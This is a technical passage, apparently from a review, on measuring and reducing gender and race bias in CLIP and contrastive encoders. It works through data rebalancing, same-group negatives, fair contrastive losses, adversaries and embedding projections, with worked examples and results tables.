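Sarridis and colleagues credit careful data selection with gains of up to 25 points. That figure comes from UrbanCars, where DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, gave 78.7% and an unfiltered crawl of similar size gave 54.1%. On CelebA, the benchmark that involves people, the advantage nearly disappeared (78.0% and 77.7%). The gap on UrbanCars may not be due to selection alone, since DFNDR-2B was introduced together with MobileCLIP2, a model family with its own training method.

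A model family can do well on one measure of bias and badly on another. SigLIP had the highest average worst-group accuracy on CelebA of any model family (87.0%), but its models preferred men's labels on about 85% of random images. SigLIP 2 greatly reduced that preference, with almost the same worst-group accuracy (86.4%). The choice between them would make little difference for sorting photos by hair colour, but it probably would for labelling pictures in which the person's gender is unclear.

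*From Global to Local* (2025) examined several ways of measuring social bias in CLIP and found that even a single measure can give different results on different test data. It also found that adapting different CLIP encoders to the same kind of frozen language model makes their representations alike, which weakens any effect of the original encoder's bias on the finished system.

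## What happens when the data, the pairs or the finished embeddings are changed

If captions teach CLIP to link nurses with women, training it on data without that link should weaken the association. If an encoder learns gender because gender separates an anchor from its negatives, drawing every negative from the anchor's own gender should make gender harder to predict from the embeddings. Researchers have tried both changes, mostly to reduce bias, but the results also test these explanations. Other methods alter the embeddings of a finished model instead.

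### Rebalancing the training data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 models to study rebalancing. They trained each CLIP model on one billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's collection of web images and text. Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives each pair a weight $q$, the probability of keeping it in the dataset.

Let $s_k$ be 1 for pairs that show or mention group $k$ and 0 for all others, let $y_r$ be 1 for pairs that show or mention occupation $r$, and let $\pi_k$ be the share that group $k$ ought to have. M4 looks for weights that satisfy

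$$\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\big|\leq\epsilon_R,\qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\big|\leq\epsilon_D$$

for every group and occupation, where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances. The left-hand condition brings each group close to its target share of the data. The right-hand condition does the same within each occupation, so that occupation no longer predicts group.

Suppose a dataset has photos of 60 male and 20 female engineers, and of 440 men and 480 women in other jobs. With a target of 50% for each gender, M4 could keep all the photos of female engineers, a third of the photos of male engineers, all the photos of other men and 92% of the photos of other women. That leaves photos of 20 engineers and 440 people in other jobs for each gender. In the real experiments, the algorithm kept 90% of the pairs, the highest rate at which it could still meet the conditions.

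An image classifier and a word search in the captions supplied the labels. The researchers balanced every combination of image and caption labels, because merging the two can hide a bias. In a small example they give, gender and occupation are strongly correlated in both the image labels and the caption labels, but the correlation disappears when the two are merged so that a label counts if either source contains it.

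### Why the two kinds of bias respond differently

To see how quickly CLIP learns and unlearns bias, the researchers split training into two stages, one on the original data and one on the balanced data. Representation bias, such as defaulting to men, depended heavily on the data used in the last stage, even if that stage was only 10% of training. Association bias, measured between gender and occupation, depended on the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last.

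A plausible reason is that representation bias depends on only two text embeddings, those of "man" and "woman". A small shift in either changes the result for every photo, and both words appear very often in the last 100 million pairs. Association bias takes more examples to correct because it depends on many occupation words, most of them much rarer, and on how each relates to the appearance of men and women.

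The rapid change in representation bias is also a clue to the cause of the male default. Word frequency alone can't explain this default in an ideal encoder, so either real encoders retain some information about frequency, or the default comes from what gender words appear with. The experiment can't separate these explanations because even the simplest version of the balanced data also removed the correlation between gender and occupation.

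Another version of the data also removed correlations between gender and about 40 proxies, which were objects that a language model had suggested as links between gender and occupation, such as briefcases, tools and helmets. Removing these correlations reduced representation bias further, particularly in models with larger embeddings and more training. This fits the explanation based on what gender words appear with. The test used ImageNet photos, which mostly show objects and animals. If tools no longer go with men in the training data, the model should be less likely to match a photo of a tool with "man".

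The researchers also give a causal argument for including proxies, extending their example of pilots and cockpits. Balancing can make gender independent of occupation in the labels, but the encoder's input is images, and the image features that identify a pilot stay correlated with gender as long as machinery is correlated with gender. Balancing machinery against gender removes that source of correlation. But the argument holds only if the list of proxies is complete, and the researchers warn that balancing an incomplete list can increase the dependence.

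Association bias was worse with the proxies than without them, although balancing still helped overall. The researchers attribute this to competition between constraints. M4 treats its constraints as penalties, so when it can't satisfy all of them, it may leave more correlation between gender and "nurse" to reduce the correlation between gender and "briefcase". The incomplete list is another possible cause.

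### How much bias remains, and what balancing costs

The same team also trained SigLIP on 10 billion examples, with and without balancing that included the proxies. They showed each model one photo of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which person had a given occupation. On FairFace portraits, balancing reduced the largest gap between the genders for any occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points, so the model chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time instead of 69%. The largest gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points on UTKFace and from 28.4 to 20.5 on MIAP, a set of everyday scenes.

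Changing the data weakened the association, but more than 70% of the largest gap remained in every test, so the correlations that M4 detected and removed can't be the whole cause. Errors by the image classifier, proxies missing from the list and competing constraints could all have contributed to the remaining gap.

Balancing improved CLIP's image classification on average but made it worse at matching images with captions, and both effects were statistically significant. The researchers traced the difference to the number of people in the data. Balancing removed about a quarter of the objects labelled "adult". This loss matters little for classifying ImageNet images, few of which show people, but it matters more for COCO, a retrieval benchmark in which about 40% of the images have captions that mention people.

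To check this, they dropped images of people at random, without balancing, and got the same pattern of better classification and worse retrieval. The worse retrieval therefore comes from losing examples of people, not from weakening stereotypes. Replacing words such as "female" and "gentlemen" with neutral ones, instead of dropping the pairs, largely avoided the drop in retrieval.

With balancing, SigLIP's accuracy on ImageNet instead rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and it ranked a correct COCO caption among its top five 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%. However, SigLIP's training data had also passed a stricter quality filter, so it's unclear whether the filter or the different model prevented a drop in performance.

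### Negatives from the anchor's own group

Changing the pairs tests a different part of the explanation. Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, draw all the candidates for an anchor from one group. If $z$ is the group and $f$ the similarity score divided by the temperature, their loss amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_i,y_i)\mid z}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}\right]\ \geq\ \log n-I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

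The only change from InfoNCE is that every $y_j$ comes from the same group as $x_i$. This changes the limit on the loss from the information the two views share to $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, the information they share once the group is known. Gender contributes nothing to this quantity when $Z$ is gender. A second version of the loss also gives the group label to the small network that computes the score, which tightens the bound but needs more computation.

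The researchers tested both versions on 100 hours of speech from 251 people. They wanted to know whether a linear probe could still identify the speaker if all the negatives came from that speaker's own recordings.

| Negatives | Identifying the speaker | Identifying speech sounds |
|---|---|---|
| From other recordings | 93.4% | 63.6% |
| Same speaker, score ignores the speaker label | 72.0% | 63.8% |
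| Same speaker, score uses the speaker label | 71.2% | 64.3% |

The drop of more than 21 points is good evidence that ordinary negatives train the encoder to represent the speaker. But 71% accuracy is far above the less than 1% expected from guessing, so most of the speaker information remained. Removing some of it also did little to improve recognition of speech sounds.

An experiment with images shows a larger benefit. The researchers trained SimCLR on a mixture of three datasets with images of different sizes and subjects. Mixing them lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photos, from 53.4% to 50.4%. When all the negatives came from the anchor's own dataset, accuracy rose to 57.5%. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. One would expect this if the encoder had been using an image's source to rule out negatives in mixed batches.

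The experiments on sensitive attributes used tables of personal records. In one table of 48,842 people, the difference between men and women in predictions of high income fell from 0.23 to 0.06 when the negatives had the same gender, while the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.69. All the methods in this comparison also limited how much information about gender the embeddings could carry. Two methods that condition on gender without a contrastive loss did almost as well, with differences of 0.07 and 0.08, so conditioning on the attribute seems to matter more than the contrastive loss.

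### What same-group negatives leave behind

Same-group negatives remove the direct reward for encoding an attribute, but not the reward for encoding its correlates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and that 80% of the women have long hair and 80% of the men have short hair. Half the people then have long hair and half have short hair, so with random negatives, hair length rules out half the candidates and lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

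Now let all the negatives share the anchor's gender. For the 80% of anchors whose hair is typical of their gender, hair length rules out only a fifth of the candidates and lowers the loss by ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. For the other 20%, it rules out four fifths and lowers the loss by ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. The average reward is

$$0.8\times0.22+0.2\times1.61=0.50$$

The training incentive to represent hair length is therefore still 72% of what it was, and anyone who reads hair length from the embedding can guess gender correctly 80% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for correlates that match gender more closely or less closely than hair length does.

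| How often the feature matches gender | Reward with random negatives (nats) | Reward with same-gender negatives (nats) | Accuracy of guessing gender from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 95% |
| 99% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 99% |

The method works best against near-perfect correlates, because it removes most of the reward for encoding them. It removes much less of the reward for encoding moderate correlates, and several of these together can reveal almost as much as a near-perfect one. If three features each match gender 80% of the time and are otherwise unrelated, a majority vote among them is right 90% of the time, and with five such features this rises to 94%. The speech result is consistent with this, since pitch, accent and microphone quality could each help identify a speaker.

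Same-group negatives also require someone to choose the attribute in advance and sort people into groups. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear which variable to use, and that a poor choice can make the embeddings less useful. Age and skin tone are harder to sort because they have no natural boundaries. *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* (2024) discusses an earlier method that uses a preset formula to weight negatives by how similar they are to the anchor in the attribute, and proposes instead to learn which negatives reduce bias.

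### Making the attribute costly to encode

A stronger approach is to choose the pairs so that encoding the attribute raises the loss. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* does this for supervised contrastive learning. For anchor $i$, let $P(i)$ be the positives, which are the other photos with the same label, such as "big nose", whatever the person's gender. Let $N(i)$ be the photos with a different label but the same gender. The fair supervised contrastive loss (FSCL) is

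$$\mathrm{FSCL}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{n\in N(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_n/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of photo $i$. Consider a positive of the other gender. If the encoder represents gender, the anchor becomes less similar to this positive, which lowers the numerator, and more similar to all the negatives, which raises the denominator. Both changes increase the loss. For a positive of the same gender, representing gender makes no difference.

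To address unequal group sizes, the researchers also made a version called FSCL+, in which every combination of label and gender counts equally, both among the anchors and among each anchor's positives. They tested both versions on CelebA and measured how differently the classifier treated people with the same true label in different groups. Each cell in the table gives this gap in percentage points, followed by accuracy.

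| Trait predicted | Groups compared | Supervised contrastive | FSCL | FSCL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Gender | 30.5, 80.5% | 11.5, 79.1% | 6.5, 79.1% |
| Attractive | Age | 21.7, 80.1% | 13.0, 79.1% | 12.4, 79.1% |
| Big nose | Gender | 20.7, 84.6% | 7.0, 82.1% | 4.7, 82.9% |
| Bags under eyes | Gender | 20.8, 84.3% | 3.8, 82.7% | 3.0, 83.4% |
| Attractive | Gender and age | 24.4, 81.7% | 19.9, 79.4% | 17.0, 77.2% |

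FSCL+ reduced the gap by 43% to 86% when protecting a single attribute, and accuracy fell by one or two points. When protecting gender and age together, it left most of the gap in place, and accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

Changing the pairs also did more than changing the data. Adding artificial faces that made attractiveness independent of gender reduced an ordinary classifier's gap only from 27.8 to 24.1 points. FSCL+ had a gap of 6.5 points without the artificial faces and 4.2 with them.

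Another version is the closest of these tests to ordinary pretraining because it needs no labels for the trait. As in SimCLR, the positive is another view of the same photo, but the negatives share the anchor's gender. For attractiveness, the gap between men and women fell from 29.4 points with SimCLR to 14.8, while accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.6%. For "big nose", the gap fell from 16.4 to 6.1. This supports the claim that the choice of negatives contributes to unequal treatment of men and women, although the classifier trained afterwards could still use correlates of gender and be affected by biased labels in its training data.

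All of these results depend on gender labels. When only half the photos had labels and a classifier predicted the others, the gap for FSCL+ rose from 6.5 to 12.8 points. With labels for 5% of the photos, the gap was 18.8 points, still well below the 30.5 points for standard supervised contrastive learning. Even a few such labels may be difficult to collect for legal or privacy reasons.

### Training an adversary to find the attribute

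Another way to deal with correlates is to penalise anything that reveals the attribute. Qi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, leave the contrastive loss as it is and add an adversary, a small network that tries to predict the attribute from the embedding. With $w$ for the encoder's weights and $w'$ for the adversary's, training solves

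$$\min_{w}\max_{w'}\ F_{\text{contrastive}}(w)+\alpha\,F_{\text{attribute}}(w,w')$$

where $F_{\text{attribute}}$ is higher when the adversary predicts better and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the adversary needs attribute labels, so a small labelled subset is enough, and the method could in principle work with CLIP's loss too.

Qi and colleagues show that if both networks are flexible enough, the best solution for the penalty alone gives every group the same distribution of embeddings. No probe could then recover the attribute, even through hair length or clothing. But if a trait is more common in one group, embeddings with the same distribution in every group can't predict it accurately for everyone.

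In practice, adversaries fall well short of this ideal. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* reports that adding an adversary to SimCLR reduced the gap for attractiveness from 29.4 to 21.9 points, while using same-gender negatives reduced it to 14.8. The adversary also lowered accuracy three times as much as same-gender negatives did. One likely reason is that an encoder can prevent one particular adversary from predicting an attribute without removing the attribute.

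Qi and colleagues also describe earlier methods that alter the positive pair. An image generator changes the apparent gender of the person in the anchor photo, and the loss pulls the embeddings of the original and altered photos together. This directly removes gender from what the two views share, but the result depends on the generator. If it changes a person's face but not their clothes, the clothes can still reveal the original gender. *FairSimCLR*, a method for photos of skin conditions, combines balanced sampling of demographic groups with a penalty on differences in their embeddings.

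### Harder negatives within each ethnic group

Same-group negatives can serve a different purpose in face recognition, where the aim is to tell individuals apart equally well in every group. The 2026 paper *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* adds a contrastive loss to ArcFace, a standard training method for face recognition. It compares three sources of negatives: everyone else in the batch, other people in the anchor's ethnic group, and the ten people in that group most similar to the anchor, as measured by the encoder.

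The researchers trained on 1.3 million photos, balanced across four ethnic groups. They measured how much the rate of false matches, in which the system mistakes two people for one, varied between groups. The measure is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if one group has all the false matches. Each cell gives the results for a smaller and a larger network on one of three test sets.

| Negatives in the added loss | RFW | BFW | VGGFace2 |
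|---|---|---|---|
| None (ArcFace alone) | 0.64, 0.88 | 0.44, 0.64 | 0.79, 0.87 |
| Everyone | 0.70, 0.76 | 0.55, 0.38 | 0.81, 0.80 |
| Same ethnic group | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.78, 0.79 |
| Ten most similar in the same group | 0.58, 0.64 | 0.42, 0.34 | 0.77, 0.80 |

The ArcFace row shows that balanced training data don't guarantee equal treatment. Restricting negatives to the same ethnic group worsened results in two of six cases. Using only the most similar people as negatives improved all six, as well as both tests of a network trained on unbalanced data. The researchers' explanation is that false matches come from the most similar pairs of people, so training has to separate those pairs especially. This fits the argument that an encoder trained on random negatives learns too little of the detail that distinguishes members of small groups.

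The RFW figures move in steps of about 0.06, as would be expected if the whole test produced only about 11 false matches. The improvement from 0.64 to 0.58 could therefore come from a single false match falling on a different group. The VGGFace2 results change in finer steps, but the improvements there are small.

The added loss didn't reduce recognition accuracy. On RFW, the smaller network correctly matched 74.1% of pairs with ArcFace alone and between 74.7% and 76.9% with the added loss. The method needs ethnicity labels only during training.

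### Methods that need no group labels

Some methods try to find neglected groups without labels. Maritn and Ogbuokiri infer subgroups by looking at which embeddings lie close together, then use these subgroups to choose both positives and negatives. They report better representation of the smaller subgroups, with accuracy close to that of ordinary contrastive learning.

Inferring subgroups avoids collecting sensitive data, but the subgroups may not match groups of people that anyone cares about. For example, the encoder might sort photos by background or lighting. The method is also circular, because if a rare group has already merged with a larger one, its members don't form a separate cluster for the algorithm to find.

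Chai and Wang (2022), in *Self-Supervised Fair Representation Learning without Demographics*, use errors instead of clusters. They repeatedly reweight training examples to lower the largest losses on a separate validation set, assuming that neglected groups will be among the examples with large losses. Boosted contrastive learning and Jang and Wang's weighting of negatives also do not need group labels.

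Ramachandran and Rattani applied a similar reweighting to faces, as the last step of a longer process. They searched about 50 million unlabelled photos for images similar to those in FairFace, used CLIP to label the matches for 40 traits, and trained with a supervised contrastive loss. The table shows how accurately a linear probe recognised gender, on average and for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy.

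| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Trained with human labels from scratch | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| Selected photos and CLIP labels | 91.1% | 84.2% |
| The same, with reweighting for fairness | 91.4% | 82.7% |

The selected photos and CLIP labels improved the worst group's accuracy by nearly 14 points over SimCLR, but the fairness reweighting then lowered it. Ramachandran and Rattani suggest that errors in the CLIP labels may have distorted the reweighting, and they acknowledge that the labels can also carry CLIP's own biases. The process still depends indirectly on human labels, because people annotated FairFace to balance it.

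### Editing the embeddings of a finished model

Many developers would rather correct a finished CLIP model than retrain it, because retraining is expensive. Al Sahili and colleagues compared three ways to do this, all of which change the text embeddings but not the image encoder.

Bias Prompts removes directions associated with an attribute. The method embeds phrases such as "male" and "female", makes these embeddings the columns of a matrix $A$, and multiplies every text embedding by

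$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The result is at right angles to every direction in $A$. A calibration step then adjusts the matrix so that pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" end up close together. The method needs no training data, but a search for "female doctor" could lose the word "female" in the process.

Using a projection to remove a sensitive attribute from embeddings can leave bias that comes from its correlates. Suppose that photos of women average 0.4 on a gender axis and 0.3 on a hair-length axis, and photos of men average −0.4 and −0.3. If the text embedding of "nurse" has the values 0.3 and 0.2 on these axes, its dot product with photos of women is on average 0.36 higher than with photos of men. Removing the gender axis lowers this difference to 0.12, so a third of it remains because of hair length.

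Prompt Array instead learns a few extra tokens (units of text) to place before a query. Training adjusts these tokens until an adversary model fails to predict a person's gender or race from the similarity scores, while a contrastive term preserves the match between images and text. This requires labelled photos, and Al Sahili and colleagues used 90,000 from FairFace. FairFace was also one of their two test sets, which may favour the method.

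SANER adds a small layer to the text encoder. In training, it changes "woman" to "person" in captions and adjusts the layer until the neutral caption is equally far from its "female" and "male" versions. It does not alter queries that name a gender, and it needs no labelled photos.

The researchers tested all three methods on four OpenCLIP models with two sets of photos, for a total of eight tests. The table shows in how many tests each method reduced skew for crime-related labels. The last column gives the share of all photos that received such a label, averaged over the eight tests.

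| Method | Gender skew fell | Race skew fell | Photos given a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | 5.9% |
| Bias Prompts | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 16.7% |
| Prompt Array | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5.3% |
| SANER | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6.4% |

Bias Prompts was the best method for gender, but it usually increased race skew and nearly tripled the number of people labelled as criminals. Skew is a ratio, so it can fall even when both groups get the label more often. In one test, gender skew dropped from 3.10 to 0.21 while the share of photos with a crime label rose from 8% to 22%. If the test had equal numbers of men and women, the rates for the two groups would have risen from about 13% and 3% to about 24% and 20%, which narrows the gap but leaves both groups worse off.

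Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that Prompt Array and SANER more reliably reduce race skew in OpenCLIP. Their results for crime support this for SANER, mainly on FairFace, but not for Prompt Array. They also state that SANER consistently reduces race skew for traits such as power, but the skew rose in six of the eight tests.

Bias Prompts was the only correction tested on OpenAI's original CLIP, and the result depended on the model's size. Gender skew for crime on FairFace fell from 1.19 to 0.11 with the smaller encoder but rose from 0.23 to 1.09 with the larger one. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction that worked on one version of CLIP will work on another.

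None of the three methods changes the image embeddings, so a linear probe would recover gender, race or age from them as well as before. These methods can help when a program compares photos with text, but not when it searches for similar photos or trains its own classifier on the image embeddings.
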